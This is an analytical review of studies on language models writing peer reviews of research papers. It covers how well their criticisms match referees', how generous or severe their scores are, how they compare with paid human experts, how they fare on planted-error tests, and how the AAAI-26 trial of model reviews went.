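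The standard check for stock criticisms is to compare the model's review with the referees' reports on a different paper. If one of the review's ten points also matches those reports, about one of the four original matches could be a criticism that fits almost any paper.

### GPT-4 as the starting point

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was the first large comparison of this kind. The researchers had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 from ICLR, all more recent than its training data. GPT-4 could read only about the first 6,500 tokens of each paper. It also extracted the criticisms from its own reviews and the referees', matched them, and rated the similarity of each match from 5 to 10. The researchers kept only matches rated 7 or higher. When they checked the matching by hand, it had a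 precision of 78% and a recall of 88%.

Their main measure was the share of points in one review that also appeared in another. On ICLR papers, an average of 39.2% of GPT-4's points matched those of a given referee, while 35.3% of one human referee's points matched another's. For the Nature journals, the figures were 30.9% and 28.6%. To make the comparison fair, they used no more of the first referee's points than GPT-4 had made about the same paper.

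Most of the overlap came from points specific to each paper. When Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's reviews with human reviews of other papers, the overlap fell to 3.9% at ICLR and 0.4% at the Nature journals. So generic criticism could account for about a tenth of the overlap at ICLR and almost none of the overlap at the Nature journals.

The overlap was greatest on rejected ICLR papers, at 47.1% for GPT-4 and 43.8% for pairs of humans. (The abstract gives 43.8% as GPT-4's figure, but the main text attributes it to the human pairs.) On papers accepted as orals, it was 30.6% for GPT-4 and 23.5% for the human pairs. Weak papers probably have more obvious faults, which makes their reviews easier to anticipate.

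GPT-4 and the referees emphasized different things. The referees were about 11 times as likely to comment on novelty and asked for ablations nearly 7 times as often. GPT-4 was 7 times as likely to discuss the implications of the research and asked for more datasets about twice as often. In a survey of researchers who had tried the system, one complained that it offered little in-depth criticism of a model's architecture and design.

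### What later studies changed

Newer models raise many more points, so their raw overlap with referees is higher. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL reviewed 50 ICLR papers from 2026 in the versions the referees had seen. GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the referees' combined criticisms, while a human referee's review covered 27% of the other referees' criticisms. But GPT-5 made a median of 36 points, including praise, and humans made 11. When the researchers limited every review to the average number of weaknesses a human listed for that paper, GPT-5 was about level with the humans.

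GPT-5 raised a larger share of the referees' serious criticisms than of their minor ones. Across the ICLR papers and 31 from *Nature Communications*, it raised 46% of the criticisms classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended changes and 12% of the minor ones. GPT-5.5 assigned these classes from the text of the reviews, so an "essential" criticism is one the referee presented as serious, whether or not it was right.

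Kim and colleagues instead limited their models to at most five points per paper. They ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on 82 Nature-family papers and gave each model access to the supplementary files and code. On average, one model's review covered 27.1% of a referee's criticisms, almost the same as the 25.8% that another referee covered, although the human reviews were about twice as long. Separately, the study had scientists rate whether the model reviews were better than the human ones.

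They also counted how often two reviewers criticised the same part of a paper, even for different reasons. A single model criticised 64% of the parts that a referee criticised, compared with 44% for another human reviewer. The three models combined covered 83% of those parts but made only 46% of the referee's criticisms. The models can therefore often predict which experiment or claim a referee will criticise without predicting what the criticism will be.

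*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure. This benchmark contains 11,000 generated reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. It covers GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, two small open-weight models (Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5-9B), and OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned on human reviews. On the 2025 papers, GPT-5 recalled 93% of the weaknesses humans had listed, while DeepSeek-V3 recalled 70%, the lowest of the five.

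| Study and model | What the percentage measures | Model | Another referee | Different paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-4, ICLR | The review's points that a given referee also raised | 39% | 35% | 4% |
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-4, Nature journals | The review's points that a given referee also raised | 31% | 29% | 0.4% |
| Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5, ICLR | The referees' combined criticisms that the review raised | 52% | 27% | not given |
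| Kim and colleagues, one model, Nature journals | One referee's criticisms that the review raised | 27% | 26% | not given |
| Żurawicki and colleagues, GPT-5, ICLR and NeurIPS | The human-listed weaknesses that the review raised | 93% | not given | not given |

The percentages are comparable only within a row. The 52% and the 93% are both for the same version of GPT-5, which listed more weaknesses than the humans in both studies, so much of the difference probably comes from how the studies matched weaknesses. Żurawicki and colleagues used Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, to judge whether a review covered each weakness. Fichtl and colleagues used GPT-5.5, gave it the full paper, and told it to leave out doubtful matches. The 93% has no comparison figure for pairs of human reviews or for reviews of different papers, so it may mostly reflect the judge model accepting matches too easily.

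A matching method can get the average right and still be unreliable on individual papers. Fichtl and colleagues repeated their matching with embeddings and got almost the same average coverage, 36% instead of 37%, but the two methods' coverage figures for individual papers correlated at only 0.50. Such matching can compare groups of reviewers fairly well, but it is poorly suited to judging a single forecast.

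### Generous and severe models

Many older studies found models far too generous. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested nine open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. When given the full text of the papers, the models had average scores between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10, about 3 to 5 points above the human ones. In a test of five models that saw only the title, keywords and abstract, the best correlation with human scores was just 0.15. The study is often remembered for this figure, but it isn't evidence about models that read the paper.

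Akella and colleagues also found that the models were off by about 5 points on the papers humans rated lowest but by less than about 1 point on those rated highest. They took this to mean that models judge good papers reasonably well, but a program that gave every paper an 8 would produce the same pattern.

In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, giving them average scores of 8.00 and 8.03. GPT-5's scores were also high, averaging 6.8 against the referees' 4.3, but they had a correlation of 0.62 with the referees' scores. Żurawicki and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5's ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other, while DeepSeek-V3's agreed much less. Subtracting a constant from a model's scores can correct leniency but not poor ranking.

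The newest models are instead harsher than human reviewers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) tested twenty models on papers submitted to ICLR 2027, before the conference had made its decisions. The rating scale that year ran from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 favouring acceptance. On a sample of about two dozen papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured acceptance for 82%, while Opus 5.5, released that September, did so for 12%. Gemini 3.8 Flash favoured acceptance for 79% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen for 8%. Of the human reviews, 31% favoured acceptance.

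Telling the models the acceptance rate did not help. When Guo asked them to give ratings of 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30% of submissions, Opus 5.5 still gave those ratings to 12%, while Opus 4.6's share rose to 92%.

The written criticisms had changed along with the scores. Guo removed the scores from the reviews by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, then asked both models to rate the paper from the remaining text. Replacing Opus 4.6's criticisms with Opus 5.5's lowered the share of favourable ratings by 35 percentage points. After another model had rewritten all the criticisms in neutral language, Opus 5.5's contained a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's contained 12. A longer list will usually match more of the referees' objections, so the 300-paper study's overlap figures for Claude, which come from Opus 4.6, may not hold for later versions.

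Rating papers harshly didn't make the models better at identifying the best ones. Guo also had them review 24 papers that had won awards at major conferences. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a rating of 1 or 2 to 16 of the 20 it didn't recognise, and its median estimate of a paper's rank among all submissions was the same for award winners as for ordinary submissions. Gemini 4 Argon did better, with a median estimate of 77 out of 100 for the award winners and 58 for the ordinary submissions.

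### How much model reviews resemble each other

Models' scores agree with each other much more than with human scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers built on GPT-5.1 and a Claude model on 60 ICLR papers. The correlation between different AI reviewers' scores was 0.49, but between AI and human scores it was only 0.15, much lower than the 0.62 for GPT-5 above. Both samples were small, and the 0.62 was measured against the average of each paper's human scores, which is less noisy than a single score.

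The models' reviews of different papers were also more alike than the human reviews were. Baumann and colleagues measured this similarity using embeddings, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.47 for humans, 0.55 for Claude and 0.65 for GPT-5.1. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, whereas the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%. Embeddings reflect wording as well as content, so the higher scores don't prove that the models made the same criticisms each time.

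Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. When both reviews came from models, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% when both came from humans. This sevenfold gap is partly due to length, because the model reviews averaged about four points and the human ones about nine. Two identical lists of four points match in 4 of 16 pairs (25%), but two identical lists of nine match in only 9 of 81 (11%). Adjusted for this, the models overlapped roughly three times as much as the humans. Asking three models for reviews therefore gives an author much less variety than asking three people.

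Model-written text has probably started to make human reviews more alike, too. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) estimated that the overlap between two reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviews of different papers overlapped by at most 1%. Pairs in which a detector flagged both reviews as written or edited by a language model overlapped more than unflagged pairs. Overlap also rose among the unflagged pairs, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because the detector misses some uses of models.

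### Repeating the same review

A model usually gives the same verdict when asked again with the same prompt. Guo ran four of the models twice on about two dozen papers. Between runs, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 each moved one paper's score across the line between 2 and 3, Gemini 4 Hydrogen moved three, and Gemini 3.8 Flash five. The two runs of each Opus model ranked the papers similarly, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.94.

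Changing the prompt can matter more. Żurawicki and colleagues gave models the same papers with a short prompt and a detailed one. They measured how consistent the ratings were with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. GPT-5 scored 0.76 on ICLR papers and 0.47 on NeurIPS papers. The other models, which were fairly small or old, scored close to zero or below, so a paper's rating depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the paper.

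Repeatability makes a model easier to study, but it isn't evidence that the model predicts the referees' judgments, since a model that gives every paper an 8 is perfectly repeatable.

### One referee or referees in general

Most of the evidence so far is about referees in general. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely to raise an objection to an ICLR paper if more referees had made it. GPT-4 raised 15% of the objections made by only one referee, 26% of those made by two, and 39% of those made by three or more.

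The results for scores are similar. Guo asked models to estimate each paper's rank among all submissions, then compared the estimates with the average rating from two referees. Opus 5.5's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with that average, compared with 0.23 for a third referee's ratings of the same 99 papers. On 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the third referee. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true advantage could be zero, but the models probably predicted the average at least as well as another referee would.

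Predicting a single referee's rating is harder. Across the 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, one referee's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two, which implies a correlation of about 0.15 between any two referees. If each rating combines a judgement that all referees share with a personal part, even a perfect prediction of the shared judgement would have a correlation of only about 0.39 (the square root of 0.15) with a single referee's rating. Any better prediction would depend on knowing the referee. These were first ratings on a four-point scale. Huang's estimates of how much referees share were higher, but they came from final scores in earlier years, which partly reflect referees conforming to one another.

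In all of these experiments, the models had no information about the individual referees. The researchers asked the models to review the paper themselves, and a model might list different objections if asked to predict what the referees would say. Researchers could test whether a model can predict a particular referee's review by giving it that person's past reviews and checking whether its predictions fit their next review better than another referee's review of the same paper. ICLR's public data don't allow this test because the reviewers are anonymous.

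## Model reviews judged against paid human experts

A model's review can be more useful to authors than the referees' reports even if it raises few of the same objections. In October 2026, two Harvard researchers reported that reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 beat those of well-paid human experts in nearly every comparison. Another model was the main judge, and three former journal editors served as a check. Studies that used other models, or measured something other than preference, have found less favorable results. The Harvard study also provides little evidence about forecasting, because its judges chose the better review and did not assess whether the two raised the same objections.

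### The Harvard comparison

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, took their human reviews from rapidPeer, a service at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science that gives university faculty feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. They used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, which came to 124 manuscripts and 134 reviews because ten manuscripts had two reviewers. The manuscripts included statistical studies, mathematical models and purely qualitative research.

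These reviewers had better conditions than ordinary referees. Experts in each field chose them, and the service paid them well and told them good work would probably lead to another paid review. They had to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey a week later, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. King, who directs the institute, and Worthington also consulted former editors of major journals, who said the reviews were among the best they had seen.

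Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it got the anonymous manuscript and the same instructions as the human reviewers, but no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it got a prompt written specially for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote this prompt before any judging began and didn't change it afterwards.

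The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company. It first decided which of seven areas applied to each manuscript: theory, methods, figures, weaknesses, framing, communication and sources. Reviews of a paper without figures, for example, weren't compared on figures. GPT-5.5 then ranked the two reviews overall and within each applicable area, and scored each review from 0 to 10. It made every comparison twice, with the reviews in opposite orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

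Both GPT-5.5 and three former editors usually preferred the model's reviews to the human experts'. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that GPT-5.5, given only the two reviews in each pair, ranked the model's higher overall every time. When King and Worthington later gave it the manuscript as well, it still preferred the model's review in at least 132 of 134 pairs and never preferred the human one in both presentation orders, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. The three former editors each judged ten pairs without knowing that a model had written one review in each, and they chose the model's review in 26 of 30 judgments (87%). King and Worthington's chart of results shows the model's reviews ranking higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area.

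King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The model's reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews, and cited no fabricated sources. This is reassuring given the common worry that language models invent criticisms. It doesn't show how many real flaws the reviews missed, since a reviewer can avoid false claims by making only safe ones.

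### How far to trust the judges

Judging each pair in both orders protects against a tendency to favour whichever review comes first. If GPT-5.5 had picked at random, the model's review would have won both times in only about 34 of the 134 pairs. The result is therefore not due to luck, but it could still reflect a consistent bias in GPT-5.5's judgments.

The most obvious concern is that GPT-5.5, as the judge, may favor text written by language models. King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in Claude's style, and Claude's reviews kept their advantage. They also kept it among pairs of similar length. These checks deal with wording and length fairly well, but they don't control for which points the reviews make. Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models make many of the same criticisms of a paper, so GPT-5.5 may rate Claude's points highly partly because it would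 have made the same ones.

With the manuscript, the judge should have been able to check whether each criticism was right. Its verdicts hardly changed, which could mean that the criticisms held up or that GPT-5.5 still judged mostly by how thorough and well argued the reviews seemed. One could test this by inserting false but plausible criticisms into the model's reviews and seeing whether those reviews started to lose.

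The editors are therefore the most important check, but they made only 30 judgments. Treating these as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 95% for the model's win rate. The real uncertainty is larger because there were only three editors, who may share tastes, and at most 30 manuscripts. The judgments can support the overall direction of the result, but not GPT-5.5's separate verdicts in seven areas.

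Claude might also have had an unfair advantage on the older manuscripts, because its training data could include research published after the human reviewer read the draft, perhaps even the finished paper. This can't fully explain the result, because the human reviewers also lost on the newest drafts in the collection, which runs to 2026. Those drafts were probably still unpublished when Anthropic trained the model.

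More importantly, King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews improved the papers. A direct test would randomly assign authors either a human or a model review, then have experts compare the revised drafts without knowing which kind of review the authors had received. Authors might ignore a thorough review because addressing it would take too much work, or act on a short one because its main point is clear.

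The study also did not measure what would happen if journals switched entirely to model reviews and lost the variety of several human referees. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, calls the methodology flawed and reads the paper as arguing that models could do all peer reviewing. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. rapidPeer instructed reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal or met a set standard, so the study leaves out the part of refereeing that informs an acceptance decision.

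### Comparisons with ordinary referees

Two other studies from 2026 compared models with the referees of medical journals and got opposite results. According to King and Worthington's summary, Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reports on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In the other study, in cardiology, editors rated the models' reviews higher than the human ones.

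In the cardiology study, *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 20 accepted and 20 rejected manuscripts from one journal, along with 77 first-round human reviews. They used Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini in "deep research" mode to produce one review of each manuscript, plus a second review of one manuscript as a check. Each model review took two to six minutes. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews in a common format, removing numbered lists and other typical signs of model writing, to hide which reviews came from models. Two editors then scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven criteria.

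The models averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the humans 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues report that the models did significantly better on five criteria: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness. By the threshold in their table, the models also did significantly better on a sixth, understanding of the manuscript. The biggest gaps were in precision and balance, and there was no clear difference in politeness. But the investigators who rewrote the reviews knew which ones came from models, and nobody checked how well the two editors agreed.

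Subject matter can't explain much of the disagreement between these two studies, since both journals are medical. The measure probably matters more. An editor scoring one review at a time may reward it for being complete and orderly, which language models are good at. Counting the variety of points favours several humans over a single model, even if each human report is worse. Preliminary results from Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, fit this explanation. An experienced editor at BMJ, the publisher of *BMJ Open*, rated reviews by fairly old models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, well above human ones for identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.1 against 2.7 out of 5). The model reviews also scored higher on comments about the writing and on constructiveness. The study covered only five manuscripts, but models apparently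 didn't have to be very capable to do well on ratings of this kind. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents to a survey at the AAAI conference also preferred model reviews on several criteria.

The choice of model still matters. In Kim and colleagues' study of papers from Nature-family journals, scientists compared whole reviews by three models with the human referees' reviews. Carnegie Mellon University reports on the project page that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, compared with 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 30.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

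If three humans reviewed each paper, a fourth reviewer of equal ability would write the highest-rated review about a quarter of the time and the lowest-rated about a quarter of the time, ignoring ties. GPT-5.2's review was rated highest, or tied for highest, almost twice as often as that. But it was also rated below every human review on 26.6% of papers, about as often as an ordinary referee's would be. King and Worthington's result was much more one-sided, but they used a later model, papers from other fields and a different judge, and their study can't separate the effects of these differences.

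The comparison is also of little use for judging prompts, because when one side wins nearly every time, a better prompt can make little visible difference.

### Why researchers plant errors

Ratings of reviews partly reflect the rater's taste, and authors may not enjoy criticism. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected feedback from 38 sessions in which researchers uploaded their own manuscripts to an automated reviewer. Users tended to rate harsher reviews as less helpful, although the correlation (−0.29) was weak enough to be chance. They agreed with 92% of the strengths the reviewer listed and 68% of the weaknesses.

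Resemblance to human reviews is no better as a measure of quality, because referees miss errors and a system that misses the same ones will resemble them more closely. Teo and colleagues therefore argue for testing whether a reviewer can find errors that researchers have deliberately put into a paper. The researchers then know the right answer in advance, without relying on referees, and can control how serious each error is. A model also can't find these errors by looking up published criticism of the paper.

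The models perform unevenly on such tests. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The worst model caught 17.0% of the flaws and the best 60.5%.

Human referees also miss most planted errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one trial in which 221 reviewers found about two of eight errors on average (25%), and another in which 522 reviewers found 2.6 of nine (29%). These rates suggest that 60.5% is good and that 17.0% is not obviously much worse than a typical referee's rate, although the errors were in different papers from Hamroun's and may have been harder or easier to find.

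Hamroun's other main finding is that 75.6% of the 800 reviews of the original articles recommended major revision or rejection, with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. Hamroun treats these as false alarms because the articles had already passed review at leading journals. But published articles can have serious weaknesses, and a reviewer can recommend major revision without claiming to have found a particular error. The figures do show that the models' verdicts are inconsistent. A model that recommends major revision every time doesn't help an editor choose between papers, however good its comments are.

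Running the reviewer on both the altered paper and the original gives a cleaner measure of false alarms, because it shows whether the reviewer also reports the flaw where there is none. Without this check, a reviewer that flagged everything would get a perfect score. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes the check and covers 12 reviewing systems and 357 planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. Detection also varied widely by type of error: GPT-5.5, reviewing the astrophysics papers with a free-form prompt, caught 60.5% of the errors overall, but between 22% and 80% depending on the type.

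Combining AI review systems catches more errors than using any one alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also add up when an author pools several reviews.

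Weaker models can make more basic mistakes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been shown.

### What *Beyond Imitation* found

Teo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Sakana AI, measured how well the same systems found errors and how closely their reviews resembled human ones. For each of 257 papers from machine-learning and related conferences, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew up a network linking the paper's claims, evidence and methods. GPT-4.1 then rewrote one passage at a time to contradict the original. One paper about defending an image-recognition model from attack said that the model's own image encoder could provide the defence, and the altered version said the encoder was insufficient. Contradictions of a main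 claim counted as the most serious, and others counted as less serious the further they were from a main claim in the network.

This produced 1,164 altered papers. Another model, o3, classified each review by whether it had caught the contradiction. It almost never marked a review of an unaltered paper as having caught one, but it recognised only about 87% of the real catches in a test, so the detection rates are probably a little low.

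The researchers tested their own system, Multi-Layered Review (MLR), against three earlier ones. MLR reads the paper twice and takes notes before writing a review. AgentReview simulates the review process, with models playing the reviewers, authors and area chairs. Liang and colleagues built LLM-Review for their study of GPT-4, and AI Reviewer comes from the AI Scientist project.

| System | Planted contradictions caught | Difference from human emphasis in weaknesses | Correlation with human scores, ICLR 2025 |
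|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 41% | 0.164 | 0.59 |
| AI Reviewer | 7% | 0.306 | 0.54 |
| LLM-Review | 6% | 0.072 | −0.01 |
| AgentReview | 6% | 0.058 | 0.20 |

The third column shows KL divergence, which would be zero if a system divided its criticisms between topics exactly as human reviewers do. The correlations use scores that GPT-4.1 inferred from the text of each review, because LLM-Review doesn't give any.

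AgentReview's reviews were the most similar to the human reviews in what they criticised and in overall wording, but they caught only about 6% of the contradictions. MLR caught far more, but its reviews were much less like the human ones, mainly because they focused on whether the research was valid while the humans said more about clarity and novelty. Yet MLR's scores tracked the human scores much better than AgentReview's did, so a system can write reviews that resemble a referee's without predicting the referee's opinion of the paper. AI Reviewer's emphasis was the least like the humans', and it still caught only 7% of the contradictions, so differing from human reviews isn't in itself a sign of skill.

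Much of MLR's lead comes from the model it used. MLR ran on Claude Sonnet 4, while the other systems used OpenAI models. Its 41% rate also counts anything caught by at least one of four reviews, and a single MLR review caught 28%. LLM-Review normally truncates the paper. When Teo and colleagues gave it the full text and the same Claude model, its rate rose from 6% to 16%. The 12-point gap between 16% and 28% is a fairer estimate of what MLR's design adds.

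Planted contradictions also differ from real mistakes. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding text, which could make them easier to spot. Teo and colleagues ran a second test on 211 papers whose authors had withdrawn them from arXiv because of an error. MLR raised a problem similar to the acknowledged one in 26% of these papers, and exactly the same problem in 16%. They say that every system did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones, but in their figures two systems did better on real mistakes when a similar problem was enough. AgentReview caught 18% of the real mistakes and 6% of the planted ones, and AI Reviewer caught 14% and 7%. The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, and this looser standard may reward vague complaints, so it is hard to say how much the planting matters.

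A bigger limitation is the kind of error being tested. Finding a contradiction requires close reading, but a consistent paper can still be wrong. In the invented example of the shrunken network, the researchers used the test images to decide how far to shrink it. If they disclose this, the paper contains no contradiction, and the reviewer has to know that the procedure is unsound. If they leave it out, the flaw is an omission, like the seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed. Planted errors also can't test how well a reviewer judges the importance of correct research.

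### A better review can be a worse forecast

When a model finds a real flaw that the referee missed, its review becomes better but less precise as a forecast of the referee's report. King and Worthington's result doesn't show how often this happened. Claude might have made most of the human expert's points and added its own, or it might have raised different problems. Comparing the points in each pair of reviews would show which. The ten manuscripts with two human reviews could also provide a baseline for how much two paid experts overlap, though ten is too few for a precise estimate.

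Models that write good reviews can also be good at forecasting. In the cardiology study, where editors had rated the models' reviews higher, a model and a referee agreed on whether to reject the manuscript in 87% of pairings, compared with 80% for two referees. The samples were small, so the models may not have been better than a second referee, but they were probably about as good. They were less successful at predicting the journal's decisions. Their recommendations matched the final decision for 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%). A majority vote of the referees matched it for 23 of 32 (71.9%), leaving out tied votes, but the referees had an advantage because the editors had read their reports. Zancanaro and colleagues counted requests for major revision as support for publication, so these figures cover only the broad verdict, not the reasons for it.

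Older models could be very poor at forecasting even this. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and Gemini with human referees on 300 manuscripts from three ophthalmology journals. The referees recommended rejecting 73% of the manuscripts, and the models 2%. A model may recognise the problems and still misjudge how much they matter to the referees. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes a model that found many of the same problems as expert evaluators but rated the papers more generously.

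If the official reviewer were a model, forecasting a review would be nearly the same task as writing one. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official review prompt and require authors to submit the resulting review with their paper, along with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. Authors could then run the same model with the same prompt and see most of its objections in advance. They could also keep revising until the review contained no objections, whether or not the paper had improved. As Turner describes the plan, the editor would also have a second model review, generated with a private prompt, and would call in human reviewers for hard cases. The private prompt would make the process harder to game, but perhaps not by much, because different models' reviews of the same paper tend to be similar.

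## The AAAI-26 trial: a model review for every paper

In autumn 2025, AAAI gave every paper in full review for its 2026 conference a review written by a language model, alongside the human ones. It was the first trial on this scale in which the people deciding on papers could read such reviews. Survey respondents rated the model's reviews above the human ones on most criteria, but few committee members said a model's review had changed their view of a paper. Other conferences have had models comment on reviewers' drafts, or on manuscripts before submission. Many reviewers have used models without saying so, which makes "human" reviews less reliable as a standard for judging these systems.

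### How the system worked

AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that the conference needed a committee of over 28,000 people. In the first phase, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got at least two human reviews and one from the model. Senior committee members and area chairs could read all of these when choosing papers for the second phase, in which additional people reviewed each paper and the authors could reply. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase saw the reviews only with the decision, so they couldn't point out mistakes in the model's review beforehand.

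AAAI labelled the model's reviews clearly and had it give no scores or recommendations. No human reviewer lost a place to it. The system took GPT-5 through a fixed series of steps:

1. Software reduced the paper's images to a standard resolution and converted the PDF into text with marked-up formulas and tables. GPT-5 received both versions, because in early tests with the PDF alone it had misread equations and tables.
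2. In the story pass, GPT-5 examined the problem, the claimed gap in earlier research and whether the evidence supported the main claims.
3. In the presentation pass, it assessed how clear and well organised the paper was.
4. In the evaluations pass, it looked at datasets, rival methods, metrics and statistics, and could run Python code.
5. In the correctness pass, it checked equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with the option of running code.
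6. In the significance pass, it searched the web for related research. Its instructions were to use only work published at leading venues and to ignore preprints.
7. It combined the findings into a draft, reread the draft against the paper to find unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and wrote a final version.

Each pass also received the results of the earlier ones. The AAAI team inspected the output for the first 30% of papers before letting the system continue. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

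A smaller model, o4-mini, then checked the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The model was not given the papers, so it couldn't check whether a criticism was true. The system relied on GPT-5's critique of its own draft for that. The team did check all 1,356 citations in 100 reviews and found only one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

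The team keeps the exact prompts secret so that authors can't tailor papers to them. This probably gives limited protection, because anyone can use GPT-5 and the team has published the order of the steps.

### What authors and reviewers thought

AAAI attached a questionnaire to every review and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about model reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The model's reviews did better on six of the nine criteria that applied to both kinds of review. The table gives the gaps reported for eight of the nine.

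| Criterion | Better-rated reviews | Gap in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | Model | 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | Model | 0.61 |
| Suggestions on presentation | Model | 0.54 |
| Suggestions on research design | Model | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | Model | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
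| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

The model was therefore better at finding technical errors and also more likely to make them. About 54% of respondents found the model's reviews useful and 20% did not. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the model judged novelty, significance and impact badly. Respondents also complained that it dwelt on trivial points and wrote too much.

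Nearly half of the committee members surveyed (46.6%) agreed that the model had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, but slightly more (49.4%) agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that it had raised important points that the human reviews left out, and 37.6% disagreed. These answers suggest that the model and the referees often raised different objections. The trial produced an unusually large set of papers with both kinds of review, but the team has not reported how many objections the model and the referees shared.

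13.8% of committee respondents said the model's review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Some may have already noticed the same problems, and others may have ignored a review they knew came from a model. People also don't always recognise what has influenced them. The effect on decisions is unknown because every paper got a model review, which left no control group.

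Participation in the survey was voluntary, and the 575 author responses about model reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers. People with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to answer, and because the model reviews were labeled, they could rate the idea of model reviewing instead of the review itself. Only the human reviews came with scores, so disappointed authors had more reason to resent the human reviewers. Resentment can't fully explain the ratings, since authors whose papers were accepted also found the model's reviews more thorough.

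The overall gaps also depend on who responded. Committee members gave 71% of the responses about model reviews but only 35% of those about human reviews, and the team averaged each set without correcting for this. If committee members had rated every review one point higher than authors did, the model's reviews would have come out 0.37 points ahead without anyone preferring them. If committee members were stricter than authors, the real preference would be larger than it looks. The team also compared the reviews within each group, and found a stronger preference for the model's among authors than among committee members. So the preference isn't just an effect of who responded, but the exact sizes of the overall gaps are unreliable.

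ICML later asked its reviewers and area chairs whether it should try labelled model reviews. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues report that 53.9% of 1,457 respondents supported some kind of trial. Only 22.2% wanted model reviews for all submissions, as at AAAI, while the other 31.7% preferred to let authors opt in. Another 29.9% opposed any trial.

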